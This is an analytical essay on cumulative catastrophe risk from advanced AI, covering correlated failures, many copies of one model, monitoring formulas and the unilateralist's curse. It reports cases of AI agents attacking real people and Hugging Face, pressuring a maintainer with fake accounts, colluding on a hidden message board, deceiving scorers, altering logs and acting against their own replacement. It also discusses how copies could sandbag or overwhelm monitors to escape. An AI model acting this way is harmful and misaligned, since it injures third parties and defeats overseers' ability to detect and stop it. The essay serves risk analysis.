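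Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint failures can be described as independent failures with hidden probabilities that the models share. The shared-flaw example has this form, since the attempts are independent once one knows whether the method works. Their criticism is serious for anyone who wants to blame companies for copying one another, but it matters much less for the cumulative risk. If alignment is hard in a way that defeats every developer, that difficulty is also a shared cause of failure, and the attempts still succeed or fail together. The distinction between a flawed method and a hard problem would matter for a developer who tries a different method, because a new method could avoid the flaw but not the difficulty.

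A more basic weakness is that all these tests measure wrong answers and faulty programs. Not knowing a fact is a different problem from pursuing goals the developers did not intend, and the two problems might be correlated across models to very different degrees.

### Whether models misbehave in the same way

Studies of misbehaviour are more directly relevant, but their results conflict. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project, which had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet and added facts to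 the model's notes showing that the target was a real person outside the test. Even with sixteen such additions, the model continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

They then put other models in the same position. Six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack even in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, though the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test. The seven may look more alike than they are, since each took over halfway through an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. But when the team ran eight recent models through 100 new simulated scenarios, models other than Mythos 5 also made the same kind of attack.

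In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. They ran ten models from five companies through 35 simulated office scenarios, 25 times each. In each scenario, the model learned of a threat, such as its own replacement, and had a chance to do something harmful about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never took the harmful option, while two of Google's Gemini models took it most often, and the highest and lowest rates differed by 62 percentage points. If the same were true of critical attempts, some developers' systems would be far safer than others, and one developer's failure would be weak evidence about the rest.

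Different rates do not prove that models fail independently, because two models could share a flaw that one shows often and the other rarely. The company may also be the wrong unit to count. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that in a simulated market where models traded by email, the rate of misaligned messages varied more than four times as much between versions of one company's models as between companies. Some of that difference arises because averages over several models vary less than single models do, and the sample was small, with twelve models from three companies. Still, a developer's next model may be as much a separate chance of failure as a rival's model, which supports counting sets of weights instead of companies.

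### Why the systems are alike, and what follows

Developers use much the same training methods and train their models on largely the same public text, so the models can inherit the same errors and gaps. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a model learning early on to fake good behaviour. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training are rewarding answers that people prefer, rewarding answers that another AI prefers, and letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These share nearly all their weaknesses because they all refine a model that has already acquired its abilities in pre-training. More unusual approaches have different weaknesses, but they are expensive or produce less capable systems. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

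People also carry methods between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and senior researchers have continued to move between the leading developers. These moves make the companies' systems more alike, and they spread solutions as well as mistakes, so they probably lower the risk of each attempt a little. But when companies hide the details of their post-training for commercial reasons, their systems will tend to become less alike.

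Customers are also concentrated among a few developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that three companies account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could cause losses for many customers at once. Insurers fear this because they can absorb many separate losses more easily than one large one. The comparison is reversed for a catastrophe that ends everything, because the world would not survive the first failure and so would gain nothing from spreading failures out.

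Similarity between systems can still raise the cumulative risk, because it can make each attempt more dangerous. Developers increasingly use models to check other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and each tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses a rival's model to look for faults in its own may therefore miss the faults that both share. Suppose such blind spots raise the chance of a flawed method in the earlier example from 10 to 16 per cent, so that the average risk per attempt is 8 per cent. The cumulative risk is then higher than that of independent attempts at 5 per cent each for the first two attempts, but lower from the third onwards, and it never exceeds 16 per cent.

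The measurements suggest that failures are correlated, but far from perfectly. If critical attempts resemble the tests at all, their risk probably has a shared part and a separate part, as in the third row of the table, and each new developer adds less to the total risk than the urn analogy implies. A developer that uses the standard method at a level of capability others have already survived adds mainly the small separate risk. One that uses a new method avoids the standard method's flaw, if there is one, but adds a risk that nobody has tested.

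When failures have shared causes, one developer's failure is also evidence about other developers' models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies treat serious misalignment in any frontier model, including a competitor's, as evidence about how hard alignment is in general, and explain why they do not expect the same problem in their own models. The reason it gives is that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong thing, are not specific to one company's training. This advice helps little unless different companies' models share flaws. It also works only if people can study the first failure afterwards, as the institute's researchers could study Mythos 5.

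## Copies of one model running at the same time

Copies of one model that share the same goals count as a single critical attempt, but the number of copies still affects how dangerous that attempt is. More copies have more chances to do harm before somebody stops them. However, if one copy tries and fails, the developer can learn that the others are dangerous too.

### Same weights, different circumstances

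Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, apart from some randomness in how a model picks each word. But they are rarely in the same situation. One copy may be summarising emails while another has a difficult programming task, internet access and several days to work on it.

A flaw that all the copies share may show in very few of them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could make a structured argument that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It uses the term "black swan" for a rare input that makes a model misbehave catastrophically. If one task in 100,000 triggers such a flaw, a developer that tests the model on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If thousands of copies then carry out a million tasks between them, the flaw will almost certainly appear, about ten times on average.

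Copies of one model can behave very differently under different conditions. After its agents attacked another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer systems in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. If OpenAI's own measurement is roughly right, a developer can learn little about copies in its laboratory from the good behaviour of copies in its products.

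### Caught before it succeeds

Clymer and colleagues reject calculating the risk from many copies of a model as if their attempts were independent, partly because a developer can react to a failed attempt. If 100 copies of a misaligned model each tried once to send the model's weights to a computer outside the developer's control, and each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the formula for independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But a company that saw one copy trying to steal its own weights would probably watch all similar copies more closely or switch them off, and many of them would never make an attempt.

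They call such a try a catastrophe attempt. A developer makes a critical attempt by building or running an AI system, and the system can make many catastrophe attempts within that one critical attempt. To keep the calculation simple, they assume that a developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it sees one clear and competent catastrophe attempt, and restores them only after its safety case has been approved again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

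Each catastrophe attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability P(succeeds), the developer catches it with probability P(caught), or neither happens and another attempt follows. The model may succeed at the first try, or at the second after one inconclusive try, or at the third after two, and so on. Adding up all these cases gives:

risk = P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each catastrophe attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the risk is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. This formula does not include the number of copies. Five attempts carry a risk of 3.3 per cent and ten a risk of 4.3 per cent, but a million carry only 4.8 per cent, because the developer will almost certainly have caught one long before the millionth.

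The risk depends heavily on the share of attempts the developer catches. It rises to 50 per cent if the developer catches only 1 per cent of them and falls to 1.2 per cent if the developer catches 80 per cent.

These figures apply only if the model makes catastrophe attempts. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it does, the risk for the whole deployment is 0.48 per cent, and a calculation of cumulative risk across developers should use this number. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable limit. To meet it, the developer would have to catch 99 catastrophe attempts for every one that succeeds.

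A developer could estimate the two probabilities by listing the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, building a safe imitation of each, and recording how often the system succeeds and how often the monitors catch it. The estimate depends on the list being complete, and Clymer and colleagues accept that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy. They also expect real developers to respond less drastically than the one in their example, perhaps by withdrawing some systems or spending more on monitoring. Other copies would then keep running, so the true risk would be higher than the formula gives.

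### Copies that learn and copies that act at once

The formula also assumes that every catastrophe attempt has the same chance of success. Clymer and colleagues say this is probably false, because a system that fails without being caught may learn how the safeguards work. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point after each uncaught attempt, while the chance of being caught stays at 20 per cent. The total risk is then about 16 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent if the chance of success stays at 1 per cent. They suggest allowing for this by giving the system a generous number of practice attempts in testing before measuring its chance of success.

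Many copies acting at the same time are a more serious problem, because the developer's advantage comes from reacting between attempts, and simultaneous attempts leave no time for that. The table assumes that copies make attempts in rounds, that the developer can react only between rounds, and that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success.

| Attempts in each round | Risk if the developer catches 20% of attempts | Risk if it catches 80% |
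|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.4% |

With a hundred attempts in a round, the risk is the same as for a hundred independent attempts. Better detection makes almost no difference in the lower rows, because detection comes too late to stop the rest of the round. A developer with many copies running therefore gains more from reacting faster than from catching a larger share of attempts.

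Clymer and colleagues describe three things that copies could do together but not alone. They could launch many attacks on the developer's computers at once to overwhelm its defences. If hospitals or power grids relied on them, they could threaten to stop working unless the developer released them. By pooling their abilities, a large group might also complete weapons research that is too hard for any single copy. A developer could test for this danger by comparing the work of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, though the copies might perform badly on purpose in the larger groups.

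Copies might start to misbehave together for several reasons. All of them might have pretended to be aligned since training and be waiting for a good opportunity. A malicious user might write a message that makes one copy ignore its safety training and pass the message on to others, much as a computer virus spreads. Or an idea might arise among the copies without any attacker and change what they try to do. A developer can limit the spread by restricting communication between copies, isolating the affected ones and making sure that its systems do not all have the same weaknesses. The last is hard with copies of a single model.

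### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a group of agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks with tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take over anything, and no catastrophe resulted. But the incident is the best evidence so far of what many copies do when they find one another.

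OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that should have been unable to communicate with each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

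About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents did not join the board, so shared weights alone did not produce the behaviour. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the prescribed way.

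Once agents had found the board, they behaved much more alike. Of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent on 11 July, after one agent posted a working way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but many joined to help the others. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR did not investigate it.

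This fits Carlsmith's definition of a single agent better than a collection of separate ones. Some copies risked failing their own task by running experiments that could benefit only the rest of the group. Copies that cared only about their own scores would have had no reason to do this. One agent gave its notes to another that had the same task and more computing budget left. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that began with its instructions.

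METR thinks the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Adding 700 copies therefore raised the chance that one shared project would succeed, which is quite different from adding 700 independent tries with a small chance each. The copies also shared the mistaken assumption that the test's scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to deceive this nonexistent check, when they could have passed within hours by submitting answers they already had.

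METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. It found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated how well those agents worked together, so the report may overstate the coordination.

OpenAI took much longer to notice the behaviour than the behaviour took to spread. One agent first messaged another on 12 May, during training. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a later alert did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI took that service offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July,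 and the agents had a new message board the next day.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. It slowed when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen the message board.

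Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Somebody saw the misbehaviour at least three times before the attack, but nobody kept the agents switched off. Seeing an attempt lowers the risk only if the people who see it understand it and have the authority to stop every copy. Otherwise, the caught-before-success formula should use a chance of being caught that is much lower than the chance of being seen.

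Evidence also supports the caveat about learning. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found access keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of a system from which OpenAI had removed the first group. The second model did not need any memory of the first attempt because the first model had left written instructions. Such material can let one model build on another's uncaught attempt.

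One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The incident gives some support to calling it a major warning shot. The claim that it might be the last is a forecast about how well later systems will hide their behaviour, and these agents hid very little from people. METR found that they tried to alter records of their actions, but the reasoning it saw was always about deceiving the automatic scoring system.

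### The UK institute's 122 runs

Copies can work together with much less contact, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

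Models took such an action in ten of the institute's 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models never did in their combined 44 runs.

The runs behind the 21 per cent figure were not independent, so it is not the chance that each new copy of Mythos 5 misbehaves on its own. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs might have contained nothing unusual if the first agent had left nothing behind. The institute also warns that a small number of runs under very particular conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off, are weak evidence about ordinary use.

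As with Hugging Face, a difficult task was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the institute also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so fixing impossible tasks would probably reduce such behaviour without ending it.

The institute noticed much sooner than OpenAI had. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This is close to the response the formula assumes, but it came after three days when nobody was watching the agents live. In the meantime, the attempt to plant malicious code failed because a project maintainer rejected it. The institute says the margin between failure and success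 was narrow in several cases.

Neither incident gives the two probabilities for a real catastrophe attempt. The agents were trying to finish a test, and a system trying to escape might be more careful about leaving messages where people could find them. But the incidents suggest how large a round in the table might be. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined one attack within a day, while the institute took three days to notice a problem and OpenAI took weeks to recognise one.

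### How many copies are running

Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents at a time, and OpenAI's tests in July involved tens of thousands. People could not supervise this many agents one by one, and the available hardware would allow far more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of autumn 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. The estimate is based on forecasts of memory chip shipments, since memory limits how many AI processors anyone can build. It covers only what the hardware could support, and delays in building data centres could postpone reaching these numbers.

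Demand for copies may not keep up with supply. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports a study by economists at Ramp, a corporate card company. They reasoned that more unsupervised agents would spread business use of AI more evenly over the week, because such agents would also work at weekends. Instead, Sunday's share of that use fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. The economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most of this work.

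That is reassuring about Ramp's customers, but both July incidents took place inside organisations that were testing models, where agents ran for days without anyone watching. A count based on customers' spending would leave out the deployments where copies have had the most freedom.

A very large rise in the number of copies would not necessarily lead to many more critical attempts. Since customers are concentrated among a few developers, most of the new agents would probably be copies of a few models, and those copies would have more chances to find one another. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can finish without help is doubling roughly every four months, which gives each copy more time to find others.

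Misbehavior is also harder to catch when more copies are running. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so people could not read them all. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the attackers were copies of that same model. They saw no sign that it had deceived them, but they could not rule it out. Developers that run millions of agents will have to use AI to monitor them, and if the monitors are copies of the same model as the agents, both the attempt and the chance of catching it depend on the same weights.

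## The unilateralist's curse

A critical attempt happens only after somebody decides that a step, such as running or releasing a more capable system, is worth its risks. When several developers could take the same step, they will rarely agree about it, and the most optimistic one can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They show that harmful steps will happen too often even if every developer wants only what is best for the world.

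Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake when he brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

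### The model

Suppose each of N actors can take a certain step, which has the same effect whichever actor takes it and whether one actor or several do. Nobody knows the step's true value to the world, V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each actor has an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased towards optimism or pessimism.

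If V is −1, an actor wrongly goes ahead when their error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of 16 per cent. Since the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the N actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance for three harmful steps.

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 2 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
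| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |

With five actors and a true value of −1, the estimates average about −1, but the highest of the five averages about +0.16, and only the highest one determines whether anyone acts. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

In the model, extra actors make beneficial steps more likely as well as harmful ones. If V is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, but five actors all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. Whether extra actors help overall therefore depends on how many of the available steps are harmful and how harmful they are.

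### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways of following it. Under this principle, someone who could act alone, and who is acting for the common good, should become less likely to act, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If the five actors in the example averaged their estimates, they would wrongly go ahead about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each decides alone. But they may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. Sharing information can itself be the dangerous step, for instance when scientists disagree about whether to reveal how to make a virus spread through the air.

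Actors who cannot communicate could each require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. A careful bidder bids less than an item seems to be worth, because the winner has probably overestimated it. Similarly, each actor should estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, since only then does the actor's choice change the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0 for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, when the true values of steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a wrong action from 50 to 9 per cent. But it also raises the chance that all four hold back from a step worth +1, from less than 0.1 to 6 per cent.

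A third approach lets actors keep their own opinions but not act on them alone. They could follow existing laws or customs, or hold a vote. In the five-actor example, a majority would wrongly approve the step 3 per cent of the time. If a vote is impossible, each actor could imagine one and act only if they expect a majority in favour. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the extra risk created by having several actors, because only one person's error would count, though Bostrom and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt this rule.

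Scientists have sometimes managed this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on combining DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. National laws work less well for steps with worldwide effects, because the country with the most favourable view of a step can allow it even if all the others forbid it.

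Armstrong (2012) proves, in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, that a rule of this kind can be stable when the actors have the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence and cannot communicate. If they all follow the rule that works best when everyone follows it, none of them can improve the outcome by switching to a different one. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

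The proof uses the chance that nobody acts, which is the product of each actor's chance of holding back. If one actor changes their rule, the expected outcome therefore changes in proportion to the size of the change. Because the actors are identical, a small change by one of them has 1/N of the effect it would have if they all made it. If they all follow the best shared rule, changing it together cannot improve the expected outcome, so one actor changing it alone cannot either.

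The result compares only rules that all actors follow in the same way, so a rule that gives them different roles, such as letting one person decide, might do better. It also assumes that the actors share goals, but an actor who would profit personally from the step has a reason to break the rule.

### Whether rational actors escape the curse

Some critics think the curse is mainly a problem for people who reason badly. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which adapts a game-theoretic analysis of jury verdicts, well-meaning actors who reason correctly would not simply act on their own opinion. Suppose three scientists each have to decide whether to write a paper that, beforehand, is equally likely to help or harm the world. Each has an impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression should consider the case in which the other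 two stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, both think the paper harmful, and the probability that it is beneficial is only 25 per cent. The scientist should therefore stay silent too.

But if all three reason like this, nobody ever writes the paper, so the others' silence is no longer evidence of what they think, and a scientist with a favourable impression should write it. To avoid this contradiction, each of the three should write the paper with a probability of about 70 per cent after a favourable impression and never after an unfavourable one. With fifteen scientists, the probability after a favourable impression falls to about 15 per cent.

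The table shows how often each way of deciding leads to a mistake, assuming that publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one.

| Scientists | Harmful paper published, each follows own impression | Harmful paper published, each reasons correctly | Good paper withheld, each reasons correctly | Wrong decision by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
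| Very many | 100% | 42% | 19% | 0% |

The objection is correct that the chance of a wrong publication need not approach certainty as the group grows. But fifteen perfectly rational scientists who cannot talk to each other still publish a harmful paper 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one scientist deciding alone. If publishing a harmful paper is a little more than twice as bad as withholding a good one, a very large group publishes a harmful paper only 12 per cent of the time but withholds a good one 69 per cent of the time. Scientists who can talk and vote do far better than they could by any private adjustment.

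Bostrom and colleagues had included this kind of reasoning among their remedies, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people can use it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, because the value of a real step is rarely a single number. An actor also has to know roughly how many others could take the step and how they are deciding. The critical essay cites research showing that people in simulated juries took account of when their vote would matter, and that companies bidding at American federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. But those companies had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, and nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe.

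### What people do in experiments

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this in eight main experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges read scenarios in which any one person could make a risky event happen. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could cause the event shared the same goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

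Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, describes one of the games, in which a group has two boxes, A and B, and a reward is equally likely to be in either. Each player privately receives a hint about where the reward is and the probability that the hint is right, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses B, in which case it must open B.

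In this game, the best threshold for choosing B is a hint that is 67 per cent reliable with two players, 74 per cent with three, and 97 per cent with fifty. In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, people act at about 76 per cent in a group of three when the reward is one cent, and at only 77 per cent in a group of fifty. If all fifty players used a threshold of 77 per cent, they would wrongly open box B in 93 per cent of the rounds in which the reward was in A. With the 97 per cent threshold, they would do so in about 5 per cent.

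The simulated figures are one modeller's fit, but they are consistent with the main finding of Lewis and colleagues. People often cause the event when their own information makes it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stops them from taking steps that look worthwhile. The first tendency usually has the larger effect, so people act too often. When only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high, the fear of responsibility reduces the excess.

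That exception could be important for advanced AI, since few organisations can train the most capable models and their leaders know that much is at stake. However, a scenario has no shareholders or rival companies, and many people usually share a company's decision, so perhaps no one feels solely responsible. The game also makes careful players look unusually successful, because some players receive hints that are almost certainly right and a group can safely wait for one of them. Developers deciding about a new system may have no evidence that good.

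### Mavericks and vetoes

History poses a problem for the principle of conformity, because many people who made progress did so against the views of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote among the officials who could have leaked them, he would probably have kept quiet. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) adds the example of Galileo, and calls it embarrassing that, on a simple reading of the principle, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

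They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did harm. They add that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the American public, which might have supported him. More importantly, the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. They think this respect has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first, so the curse may do more harm today.

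The 2013 draft also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. If past gambles on new ideas were independent, their long run of success would be strong evidence that such gambles are worthwhile, but they could all be parts of one large bet on the benefits of science. This reply is hard to test, and it could be used to defend the principle equally well if history had gone the other way. The point about changed conditions is better because it can be checked field by field.

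Critics also object that requiring consent lets the most pessimistic person block something good. The model supports this objection. If five actors must all agree to a step worth +1, at least one will wrongly refuse 58 per cent of the time, the same rate at which at least one of five wrongly takes a step worth −1. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse, citing as one example the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. They suggest majority voting as one possible remedy because it favours neither action nor inaction, but add that its well-known problems might be a reason to prefer another voting procedure.

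A majority can still be less informative than it looks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion on some question from the same guru. Actions the guru approves of then seem to have broad support, but that support reflects one person's judgement, whereas the other 10 per cent may each have reached the opposite view independently. Voting's advantage in the model depends on people's errors being at least partly independent.

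Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. He expects the curse to do most harm where disasters are rare and extreme, where regulation is weak, or where a technology is new. Future AI seemed to him to fit all three descriptions, though the AI of 2016 did not.

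### Releasing or scaling up an AI system

The unilateralist's curse applies best to AI when one developer's action changes the situation for everyone. Suppose several companies separately discover a training method that would make all AI systems much more capable, and each has to decide whether to publish it. Once one company does, the others' restraint achieves nothing. The same is true of publishing a model's weights. The curse applies less well to releasing a model as a paid service, because the company can withdraw it, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder for reversible actions.

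Suppose the step has a true value of −1 and the three leading frontier developers can all take it. The chance that at least one does is 40 per cent, rising to 58 per cent if Meta and Alibaba can take it too. These figures assume independent errors, but the companies' errors are probably correlated, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If an error common to all five accounted for half the variance in each company's estimate, the chance that at least one of the five takes the step would be about 41 per cent. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make its remedies less effective, because neither voting nor exchanging evidence can correct a mistake that every company is making.

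The model only partly fits scaling up, meaning training a larger and more capable system. It assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it, but a careful company may be less likely than a careless one to build a misaligned system. It also assumes that a second actor taking the same step changes nothing, but a second company's system could fail even if the first one worked. Developers have other motives too, though the curse would exist even if they cared only about the common good. A company that expects to profit might release a system it knows to be harmful on balance, and pressure from competitors can push in the same direction.

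A vote among developers would raise the question of who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. Researchers who refuse to build powerful AI for this reason would have no vote, so the result would lean towards going ahead. Including everyone the step would affect avoids this, but many of them would lack the technical information, and sharing it would sometimes be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also warn in the 2013 draft that the principle could make a powerful group stronger by helping its members coordinate. For example, society is better off when the bosses of a criminal cartel cannot agree. An arrangement that let a few AI companies settle safety questions together might also help them fix prices.

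### The curse and cumulative risk

The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse and the cumulative risk of independent attempts. For the curse, p is the chance that one actor misjudges a step rather than the chance of a catastrophe, and N is the number of actors who could take the step rather than the number of attempts.

Cumulative risk and the unilateralist's curse can each occur without the other. If only one developer can act, and it makes twenty attempts with an independent 2 per cent risk each, the cumulative risk is 33 per cent but there is no curse. There is also no curse if many developers judge every step perfectly, but the risks would still add up if they all correctly concluded that a 2 per cent risk was worth taking each time. Ten companies that could each publish the same dangerous method face the curse even though a single publication would do all the harm.

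The remedies differ as well. A vote makes developers less likely to take a step whose harms outweigh its benefits, but it does not lower the risk of the steps they approve. A better alignment method lowers that risk without changing who decides.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose that ten proposals to build a dangerous system come up one after another, that each has a true value of −1, and that building any of the systems carries an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. A single developer who judges each proposal separately would build 1.6 systems on average, for a cumulative risk of about 8 per cent. If any of five such developers could go ahead with each proposal, they would build about six of the ten systems on average, and the cumulative risk would be about 25 per cent.

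## The least careful developer

Developers differ in how well they judge a dangerous step and in how much risk their systems carry once they have taken it. Suppose five developers make one critical attempt each, with independent outcomes. Four run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and the fifth runs a 20 per cent risk, so the cumulative risk is 23.2 per cent. Halving the risks of all four careful developers lowers this only to 21.6 per cent, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 13.5 per cent. Even if the four careful developers eliminated their risks, a 20 per cent risk would remain.

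### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual efforts can combine to produce a shared good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems and explains it with the example of a city's defences. If the city's safety depends on the total strength of its wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers come over the lowest point, everyone's safety depends on the laziest builder, which is a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, everyone's safety depends on the best builder, which is a best-shot problem.

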